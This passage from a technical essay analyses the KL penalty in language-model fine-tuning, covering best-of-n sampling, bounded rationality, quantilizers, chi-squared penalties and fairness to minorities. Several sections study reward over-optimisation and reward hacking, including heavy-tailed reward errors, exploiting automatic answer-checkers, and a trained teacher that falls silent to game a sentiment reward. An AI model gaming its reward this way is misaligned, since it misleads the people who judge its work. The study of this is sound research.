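| β = 2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| β = 1 | 4.2 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 10.3 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| β → 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The last column is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that the agent would accept in exchange for giving up the choice, after accounting for the penalty on deliberation. It equals β·log Z, or equivalently r_max minus β times the logarithm of the average number of draws. As β shrinks to zero from above, the certainty equivalent rises to the highest available reward, and as β grows without bound, it falls to the reference's average reward. As β approaches zero from below, it approaches the lowest reward, here 0, as if an opponent were choosing.

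The number of draws depends on the rewards, not on the number of options. Splitting B into a thousand equally good wordings leaves the average at 4.2. Ortega and colleagues compare the problem to finding a long straw in a huge unsorted pile, where nobody can measure every straw. A language model choosing among all possible texts is in much the same position.

### Paying a system to depart from its habits

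Control theorists derived the same formula in a different way. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), considers a system that moves randomly between states according to its passive dynamics when nobody intervenes. The system "can be paid" to behave differently. Before each move, the controller promises a payment for each possible next state, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its passive one. The expected payment is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the passive one.

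If the reference in the A/B/C example represents the passive dynamics, an agent following the β = 1 policy incurs a penalty of 1.44 nats each time it produces C, 0.44 for B, and −0.56 for A. The average penalty under this policy is 0.25 nats. The penalties equal the implicit rewards that DPO assigns at β = 1.

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives the example of a fair coin for which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The best policy biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38, compared with 0.5 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for forcing tails. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, derive the general solution, which is the uncontrolled dynamics multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost.

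Todorov chose KL divergence largely because it makes hard control problems linear, and therefore much easier to solve. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the approach to a family of divergences, so KL isn't the only measure with this advantage. In some physical systems, however, the KL cost has a direct meaning. When a controller pushes an object subject to random noise, the divergence reduces to the usual quadratic energy cost of pushing.

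The comparison with a language model fails because the coin becomes fair again when the controller stops using resources to bias it, while a fine-tuned model doesn't drift back towards its reference after training. Training has changed the model's weights, so the new behaviour is now its default. If the change used resources, the developer used them once, whereas Todorov's controller uses them at every step.

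### Best-of-n sampling

One common method does pay for every answer. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Nobody retrains anything. Researchers have long used a simple formula for how far this moves the output from the reference:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the n responses are very unlikely to include repeats, as with long texts, but otherwise it can be far too high. If there are only two possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of one half, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

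In the A/B/C example, the best of 100 samples is C 99.4% of the time, and the divergence is 2.95 nats. With n = 1,000, the bound rises to 5.9 nats, but the actual divergence is 3.00 nats, the same as for a policy that always produces C. Drawing ten times as many samples therefore adds only about 0.05 nats of divergence.

Where the formula is accurate, the number of draws needed rises steeply with distance. A best-of-n sampler would need at least 1,100 draws per prompt to reach the 6-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for their style tasks, and about 60,000 to reach their 10-nat target. Their trained policies produced each answer in a single draw.

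Beirami and colleagues also prove that the response chosen from n draws beats a fresh one from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% with 4 draws and 99% with 100, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few draws. An agent with limited resources therefore has a good reason to stop after a few, and its answers will resemble the reference's because it stopped early.

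### Cheapness without authority

If this reading is right, the reference model deserves no deference. A common response has an advantage over a rare one because the agent finds it sooner, and the agent needn't believe it is better. Ortega and Braun describe an agent with unlimited resources as perfectly rational, always taking the best action, and an agent with no resources as following its prior. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* applies the same idea to human movement, where the prior strategy is what a person falls back on when they have no capacity to deliberate.

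This reading disagrees with the Bayesian one, even though both use the same formula. A limited agent should lower β whenever computing takes fewer resources, and if computing took no time or resources, it should set β to zero and ignore its default. A Bayesian would still need a prior in that case, because computing power doesn't supply missing evidence.

If several options tie for best, the default can still affect the agent's choices as its resources grow without limit, because the limit keeps the prior's ratio between those options, as noted earlier. Ortega and colleagues state instead that the agent spreads its choices evenly over them. But an agent with unlimited resources would have no reason to insist on the prior's ratio.

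On this reading, the default also depends on whose resources are being spent. Behavior that takes few of a developer's resources to produce may not be what users would choose. The savings give users a reason to accept it only if they share in them, for example through lower prices or faster answers.

### Is the penalty a computing bill?

In preference fine-tuning, the reference can be read as the starting point of an agent with limited resources only if distance from it uses up some scarce resource. Generating a token takes the same amount of computation whether the policy is 1 nat or 30 nats from its reference, so inference compute, the obvious candidate, is not that resource.

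Beirami and colleagues mention several methods for distilling best-of-n, which train a new model to produce similar responses directly. If the imitation is perfect, the distilled model has the same distribution as the best-of-n sampler, and so the same divergence from the reference. But with n = 100, the sampler generates a hundred responses for each one that the distilled model generates. Any measure of resource use that depends only on a system's distribution and the reference distribution would therefore be the same for both systems.

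Gottwald and Braun raise the general objection that the theory's information cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, not on the process in between. When time, memory and power all matter, a single number can't determine how to weigh them. Ortega and colleagues concede that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information costs and the standard computer-science measures of time and memory.

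Limited resources are more likely to matter in training, since moving a policy further from the reference may well take more updates. But those updates already use machine time, which developers can limit by stopping early. Ziegler and colleagues' policies fell short of the penalised optimum after the usual amount of training, so limited resources were already constraining them in addition to the penalty. The penalty also adds computation, because it requires running the frozen model on every sampled response.

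The theory's account of deliberation fits early stopping better than it fits the penalty. If an agent had to calculate the best trade-off between reward and the resources used in thinking, that calculation would use resources too, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by supposing that the agent pursues reward until something interrupts it. Only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off, so Gottwald and Braun treat it as an "as if" description. A developer who maximises reward with no penalty and stops when the money runs out is quite close to this agent. A developer who writes the KL term into the objective has chosen the trade-off deliberately and needs some other reason for it. Beirami and colleagues offer one, that a small divergence preserves the reference model's capabilities, but this reason concerns quality rather than saving resources.

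Limited resources do justify starting from a good model. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces, and a response with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion samples to appear. Starting from the SFT model's weights therefore saves an enormous amount of search. But initialising the policy and serving as the reference are separate roles, and an agent can start from the SFT model without being penalised for moving away from it.

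### Responses that the reference never gives

The infinite penalty on responses that the reference never produces is often useful in control problems. Todorov welcomes it because it rules out physically impossible moves, such as jumping straight to the goal. Kappen and colleagues use it in a block-stacking task, where the uncontrolled dynamics allow a block to move only to a neighbouring position. The penalty also suits an agent that searches by sampling, because the agent can only find responses that it draws.

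This account is wrong for a model in training. A person can write an excellent answer that the model would never have produced, and a few updates of supervised fine-tuning can make that answer likely with an ordinary amount of compute. The account can fail in the same way when the reference probability is very small but not zero.

Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, object to the infinite values for a different reason. They want to model people, whose choices tend to stay near their previous ones. In their data, players received 40 tokens in each of 20 rounds and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Most players' average contribution shifted by less than 5 tokens from one round to the next. If a player has always given 20 tokens, KL divergence is infinite whether the player switches to 19 or to 0. Replacing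 the zero probabilities with small ones keeps the values finite, but Evans and colleagues found they still grew very quickly in the early rounds.

Evans and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance, which treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. The distance from 20 tokens to 19 is then 1, and the distance from 20 to 0 is 20. They illustrate the proposal on existing data but so far haven't trained agents under the new constraint. They say it makes most sense when actions have a natural order.

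Responses to a prompt have no such order. Evans and colleagues suggest using one fixed distance between all pairs of actions in such cases, but that would change how the default works. Suppose that moving probability between any two responses in the A/B/C example incurs a penalty of 1.5 units of reward per unit of probability. Moving it from A to C gains 2, so all of A's probability moves. Moving it from B to C gains only 1, so B's probability does not move, and the policy becomes (0, 0.25, 0.75). C's rarity under the reference makes no difference. A distance based on meaning would be subtler, but somebody would have to decide which responses count as similar, and that decision would shape the default as much as the choice of reference does now.

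### Which default would such an agent choose?

So far we have taken the default as given. An agent with limited resources would want to choose it well, because a good default leaves less deliberation to do. Economists study this problem as rational inattention, an approach that Evans and colleagues trace to Christopher Sims.

Suppose that the agent meets different situations w with frequencies p(w), follows a policy π_w in each, and has a single default q for all of them. Write π̄ for the average of its policies, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The average cost splits into two parts:

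Σ_w p(w)·KL(π_w‖q) = Σ_w p(w)·KL(π_w‖π̄) + KL(π̄‖q).

Only the last term depends on the default, and it is zero when q = π̄, so the best default is the average of the agent's optimal behaviour. The remaining penalty is the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the agent's behaviour varies with the situation.

A language model's reference already depends on the prompt, so for a single prompt, "situations" have to differ in something else that changes the reward, such as the user or the product. If there is only one reward, the average policy is the same as the policy for that reward. In the A/B/C example, the agent would then make "always C" its default, rather than an SFT model that prefers A, and get the full reward of 2 without a penalty.

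A default becomes useful when rewards vary. Suppose that the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 on 80% of occasions and 2, 1 and 0 on the rest, with β = 1. The best default is then 11% A and 89% C. B gets no probability because another option is always better, even though B is never the worst. This default raises the average certainty equivalent to 1.63, from 0.80 under the original reference of 70% A, 25% B and 5% C.

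A pretrained model is also an average, but of text that many people wrote for their own purposes. It would be the right default only for an agent whose best behaviour happened to have the same distribution. The SFT model is closer to the right default. Neither model changes as the policy improves, though the average of the agent's optimal behaviour can be known only once the agent has found that behaviour. Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy would bring the default closer to that average.

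There are still practical reasons to keep a fixed default. Evans and colleagues don't use mutual information because it depends on how often the agent takes each action overall, which generally has to be approximated, whereas the divergence from a fixed prior is easy to compute. A broad default also suits a developer who doesn't yet know which rewards will apply, because it keeps many different responses available. But developers have usually trained the reward model before they apply the KL penalty, so they already know which reward the policy is meant to maximise.

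## Does staying close to the reference protect against a wrong reward?

Developers know which reward the policy will maximise, but not whether it is right. The reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those that annotators compared, and training towards high scores tends to move the policy to such responses. The conservative argument for penalising distance from the reference is that the penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model scores more reliably. Unlike the Bayesian reading, this argument doesn't assume that common responses are good. It also doesn't assume that distance from the reference uses up a scarce resource.

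### The penalty as a worst case

Suppose that the reward model overrates response y by c(y), so that the true reward is r(y) − c(y). A negative c means that it underrates the response. The derivation of the tilted policy showed that J(π) never exceeds β·log Z. The same holds with c in place of r, so

E_π[c] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β·ln E_ref[exp(c/β)],

where E_ref averages over the reference model's responses. Adding E_π[r − c] to both sides gives

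J(π) ≤ E_π[r − c] + β·ln E_ref[exp(c/β)].

The two sides are equal when c = β·log(π/π_ref), so J(π) is the minimum of the right-hand side over all possible errors. Maximising over policies gives the dual form of the fine-tuning objective:

max_π J(π) = max_π min_c { E_π[r − c] + β·ln E_ref[exp(c/β)] }.

The same inequality guarantees that, whatever the error, a policy's true average reward is at least J(π) − β·ln E_ref[exp(c/β)]. The subtracted term measures the size of the error, and it is small when responses are only slightly overrated or when the overrated responses are rare under the reference.

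A behaviour's rarity under the reference protects against overrating only up to a point. Suppose β = 1 and the reward model is right about everything except one behaviour, which the reference shows once in a million responses. The size of the error is 0.00015 if the reward model overrates that behaviour by 5, 0.02 if by 10, and 6.2 if by 20. The error begins to rise steeply when the overrating is near β·ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. At β = 0.1 the steep rise begins near 1.4, so a weak penalty protects only against much smaller overratings.

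*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) reached nearly the same result for agents with limited resources. In the game it describes, the agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount c from the reward of each option. The adversary incurs a penalty of E_ref[exp(c/β)], without the logarithm. Minimising the paper's expression over a constant added to every c recovers the logarithm, up to a term that doesn't depend on the policy. The paper also proves that, at the solution, the amounts subtracted make all the agent's options equally good.

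In the A/B/C example at β = 1, the worst-case errors are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44, which leave every response with a true reward of 0.56. Every difference between the reward model's scores is then an error. Hardly anyone believes this of a real reward model. The guarantee is useful only if real errors are smaller, as measured by the exponential average.

### Over-optimisation

Suppose instead that the reward model is right about A and B but gives C a score of 2 when its true reward is 0. At β = 1, the size of this error is 0.28 and J is 0.56, so the guaranteed minimum true reward is 0.28. The policy's true reward is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the reference. It is 0.33 with a stronger penalty (β = 2) and 0.35 with a weaker one (β = 0.5). As β approaches zero, the probability that the policy produces C approaches one, and its true reward falls to zero. The proxy reward, meaning the reward model's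 score, keeps rising as β decreases.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores under both the smaller models and the true reward.

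With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, the gain in true reward closely followed

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. Under this formula, the true reward peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which the gain returns to zero. Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed the fall in true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

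Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimisation, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate test, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the true reward, and it acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, staying close to the reference protects against a wrong reward, but a developer can get the same protection by monitoring the divergence and stopping training early enough.

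But distance from the reference may not be the only thing that matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference gave a higher true reward than a single stage of training, although a single stage with a suitably weaker penalty should have the same optimum.

Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the true reward.

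How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much people have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model this with true rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, τ the KL budget and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

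σ·√(2·min{τ, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from τ follows from the inequality behind the dual form, with the true reward in place of the error. The limit from M holds because nobody can reliably identify good responses that no comparison covers. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one leaves some of the information from the comparisons unused.

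They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would justify a budget about 6.2 nats larger. With a fixed β, as shown earlier, more comparisons never outweigh the reference. The conservative argument gives developers a reason to loosen the penalty slowly as comparisons accumulate.

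### Heavy-tailed errors

In a light-tailed distribution, such as a normal distribution, extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, while in a heavy-tailed one they become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference.

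The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the proxy reward overrates a response from the reference by more than x with probability 1/x³. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1% gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. For errors above one million, raising the probability to just one in 100,000 achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Almost all of this policy's responses are ordinary, so its true reward is about the same as the reference's.

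The dual form shows why the guarantee fails here. When an error is heavy-tailed, E_ref[exp(c/β)] is infinite for every β. The guarantee then subtracts an infinite amount from J(π), which leaves a lower bound of negative infinity.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. When the exponential averages are finite, we can see why by splitting the tilt exp(r/β) into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Because the true reward and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't change the effect of the first, so the policy moves towards truly good responses just as it would with a perfect reward model.

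To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search found no way to exploit the reward model while staying close to the Llama model, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

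Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why the true reward falls in Gao and colleagues' curves, because it shouldn't fall if the errors are also independent of it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this independence fails in practice. They give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed and the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but errs only on middling responses. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then eventually favors middling responses, since only they can benefit from a large error. A reward model that is most reliable on clearly good answers could behave this way.

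### Rare behaviours and quantilizers

Even with light tails, a KL budget only loosely limits any particular rare behaviour. Suppose again that the reference shows some behaviour once in a million responses. If a policy raises its probability to q and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged, the divergence is approximately q·ln(1,000,000·q) + (1 − q)·ln(1 − q). A budget of 4.6 nats allows q to reach about 38%. If all other responses have equal proxy rewards and this behaviour's reward is even slightly higher, the optimal policy uses the whole budget to make the behaviour more likely.

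Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different rule, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's responses by proxy reward and samples at random from a top fraction. If that fraction is 1%, each response is at most 100 times as likely as under the reference. The divergence is ln 100, the same 4.6 nats, but the quantilizer produces the one-in-a-million behaviour at most once in ten thousand responses.

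A quantilizer's guarantee is also simpler than the KL one. Suppose the proxy never underrates a response and overrates responses by k on average under the reference. A quantilizer with fraction f multiplies each response's probability by at most 1/f, so the proxy overrates its responses by at most k/f on average. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, provided their average is finite. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee under these assumptions. If the proxy can underrate responses without limit but overrate them only by a bounded amount, imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

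In practice the gains were uneven. Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with deliberately imperfect rewards. In all three, the quantilizers beat a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy, but they clearly beat imitation only in one, where a robot hops forward. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, and there the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation. They had to learn the top fraction from a few hundred human games, which adds errors that the theory leaves out.

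Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it can only return one of the n samples. With n = 100, the one-in-a-million behaviour again appears at most once in ten thousand responses.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another way to limit rare behaviours is to change the divergence. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared grows far more when a policy makes a rare response common. Moving from the reference to the policy changes the average error by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference. This bound holds for any error with finite variance under the reference, including many heavy-tailed errors. The two heavy-tailed policies above had KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100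 million.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this to bound how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's average reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times √(1 + χ²). If both distributions share prompts and the reference generated the responses used to train the reward model, this factor is as follows for the rules above.

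| Rule | KL (nats) | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour | √(1 + χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget, all used on that behaviour | 4.6 | 38% | about 380 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 4.6 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% | about 7 |

If the reward model is off by 0.01 on its training distribution, the bound is 0.1 for the quantilizer and 3.8 for the KL budget. A bound of 3.8 gives no protection when rewards can't exceed 1.

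Tang and colleagues also study the common practice of clipping each response's log-ratio to keep training stable. Clipping introduces an error that more data doesn't remove, and it can weaken the penalty where protection matters most. With a clip at 5, the policy that shows the rare behaviour 38% of the time would incur a penalty for about 1.6 nats instead of 4.6.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the idea into a training objective. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ above zero under the base policy, which plays the role of the reference. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, they prove that

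true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

For example, if ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations means the true reward has risen. Maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ² therefore maximises a lower bound on the true gain. The bound doesn't guarantee that any policy will achieve a positive gain. A developer also needs some measure of the true reward to estimate ρ.

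In the language model experiment, a larger reward model again defined the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the variation between KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent. Both results also depend on using the true reward to choose the penalty strength, which developers normally can't do.

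The choice of what to compare mattered more for agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a system that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. Small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels, so penalising differences in actions did not improve on the base policy. Penalising differences in both the states the system reached and the actions it took worked much better, and KL then did almost as well as chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

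*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty in a method similar to DPO. It bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of any comparison policy, and the bound is tighter when the data cover the comparison policy better. If the reference often produces the kinds of responses a good policy would give, the trained policy should perform nearly as well as that policy, even when the reward is unreliable on other responses.

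### Closeness to an imitator

So far we have assumed that the reference model itself is trusted. In practice, people trust the humans whose answers the SFT model imitates, and the model only approximates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to an imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the people being imitated.

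Suppose the trusted people never show some behaviour, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million because its data can't rule it out. The imitator is a nearly perfect model of these people, with KL(people‖imitator) equal to a millionth of a nat. A policy whose KL(policy‖imitator) is at most 4.6 nats can still show the behaviour 38% of the time, and its divergence from the people, KL(policy‖people), is then infinite. Imitation training keeps KL(people‖imitator) small and the KL penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but together they place no limit on KL(policy‖people).

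Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is hard to close with more data. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to many actions people would never take, especially simple ones. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the ones that earn a high reward. In their idealised model, a policy that starts when some simple, unprecedented event occurs can earn nearly the maximum reward with a small total divergence. The bound on this divergence doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, which happens extremely slowly.

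In a less extreme test, Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a second copy learned to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which earned a safe, neutral score. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because the reference model was likely to continue a pattern of silence. Even with 10 nats, the teacher was often silent. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations to the trained teacher's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

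A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this. The result was bad but harmless. The experiment didn't test their claim that nearly optimal behaviour tends to be simple, but it does support their advice to consider a conversation's total divergence and not only the divergence per token.

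Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers every plausible hypothesis about what the trusted people would do, gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for large language models.

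### What the argument needs

The conservative argument depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the reference is acceptable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with automatic answer-checkers, finds that a KL limit keeps exploitation of the checker rare only if the limit is tight and such exploitation is already rare under the reference. If the reference shows a harmful behaviour 10% of the time, a policy can raise this to 25% at a divergence of 0.09 nats. A poor reference also leaves no good choice of β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty then keeps the policy's performance poor, while a weak one lets the policy exploit the reward's mistakes.

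*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from, and the same question applies to any reference model. Pretraining on more text won't necessarily produce a trusted distribution because, as Hubinger and colleagues warn, the text a model learns to predict may include the outputs of other AI systems, some of them harmful.

The second condition is that the reward's errors are small enough on responses drawn from the reference. For the standard penalty, the average of their exponential must be finite and small. A chi-squared penalty requires only that their variance be small, and a quantilizer requires only that the reward not overrate responses by much on average. Even these weaker conditions are difficult to check. If people carefully review 10,000 of the reference's responses, there is a 99% chance that they never see a behaviour that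 occurs once in a million responses. Fine-tuning with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could still make that behaviour common.

Where both conditions hold, the argument can also help in choosing the reference model. The reward model should be most accurate on responses like those that annotators compared, so the model that wrote those responses is a natural reference, provided its behaviour is acceptable. Whether that model is already in place is irrelevant to this argument. The argument also implies that the penalty should weaken as the reward model improves.

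## Is the reference a status quo that deserves deference?

The fourth reading, unlike the conservative argument, gives weight to the fact that the reference model is already in place. It holds that existing behaviour should stand until people have a strong enough reason to change it. Many institutions work this way. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, needs the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

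### A burden of proof

The formula for the tilted policy's odds shows how strong a reason, measured in reward, is needed to outweigh the reference under the KL penalty. If one response is k times less likely than another under the reference, the optimal policy makes them equally likely only when the less likely one's reward is higher by β·ln k. For k = 1,000, that difference is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 6.9 at β = 1.

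If the rewards keep their Bradley–Terry scale, this lead means the rarer response has to win a fraction k^β/(1 + k^β) of comparisons.

| Times rarer under the reference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 56% | 76% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The penalty therefore resembles an unusual supermajority rule. A legislature announces its threshold in advance and usually applies it to every proposal of a given kind, but the penalty's threshold is higher for responses that are rarer under the reference model, and annotators never see how rare a response is. A response that misses the threshold still gains some probability, whereas a failed amendment changes nothing.

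A factor of 1,000 is not unusual for whole responses. If each token of a 50-token answer is on average 13% less likely than the corresponding token in another, the whole answer is about 1,000 times less likely. If many wordings express the same answer and earn the same reward, k is the ratio of the answers' total probabilities, which may be much less extreme. In experiments with the open model Llama-2-7B, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) found that the reference model's probabilities were more lopsided than the reward model's on the same pairs of responses. It warns that a reference split of 99 to 1 can make the trained model discard minority opinions, and that replacing KL with any other f-divergence, a family that includes chi-squared, doesn't prevent this.

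The burden is also heaviest for responses that the reference rarely produces, where the evidence is worst. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for these responses.

A KL budget limits how far the policy can move from the reference however large the reward, whereas a large enough reward can always overcome a KL penalty, provided the reference gives the response some probability. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studies companies that take business advice from a vendor's model, and represents the vendor's constraints as a limit on how far recommendations can move from the model's default. Reversing a default that the model picks 90% of the time takes at least 0.51 nats, rising to 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Park's baseline is a model that the vendor has already aligned, so applying these figures to preference fine-tuning is an extension.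 Under that extension, with a budget of 1 nat, the alternative to a 99% default could reach only about 36%, even if every annotator preferred it.

### What the penalty protects

At the optimum, average reward is never below the reference's. The proof takes one line. The reference is itself one of the policies that training could choose, and its divergence from itself is zero, so the best policy must satisfy

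E_π\*[r] − β·KL(π\*‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r].

Average reward therefore has to rise by at least β for each nat of divergence from the reference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses the same inequality to infer that a small gain in reward implies a small divergence, and takes this as a reason to expect preference training to leave a model's stored knowledge mostly intact.

Individuals have no such guarantee. Suppose that 60% of people value response x at 1 and y at 0, that the other 40% value x at 0 and y at 1, and that the reference produces each response half the time. If the reward is average utility, x scores 0.6 and y scores 0.4. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces x about 88% of the time. Average utility rises from 0.50 to 0.58, while the minority's falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

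Fitting a reward model to votes would leave this minority even worse off. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the optimal policy then multiplies the reference's probabilities by the vote shares raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority gets its preferred output 98% of the time, and the minority's utility drops to 0.02.

A KL budget limits individual losses to some extent. By Pinsker's inequality, a budget of τ nats caps the loss at √(τ/2) for anyone whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.02 nats caps the loss at 0.1, but a budget of 1 nat caps it at 0.71, which offers little protection.

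In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, the default is each party's disagreement point, the utility it receives if the parties fail to agree. Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over these points, among outcomes that leave no party below its own. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists the properties that characterise this solution, including symmetry between the parties, Pareto efficiency, and independence from the units in which each party measures utility.

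If we take utilities under the reference as the disagreement point, bargaining leaves the x/y example at 50/50, because any change would make one group worse off. Suppose we add a compromise response z that everyone values at 0.8, and the reference produces x and y 49% of the time each and z 2%. Both groups start with a utility of 0.51. Nash's solution is to produce z every time, which gives everyone 0.8. The tilted policy at β = 0.1 produces x 70% of the time, z 21% and y 9%, which leaves the minority with 0.26. The penalty limits the probability of z because z is rare under the reference, even though everyone would be better off with z. Unlike a disagreement point, the penalty doesn't prevent a group from ending up worse off than it was under the reference.

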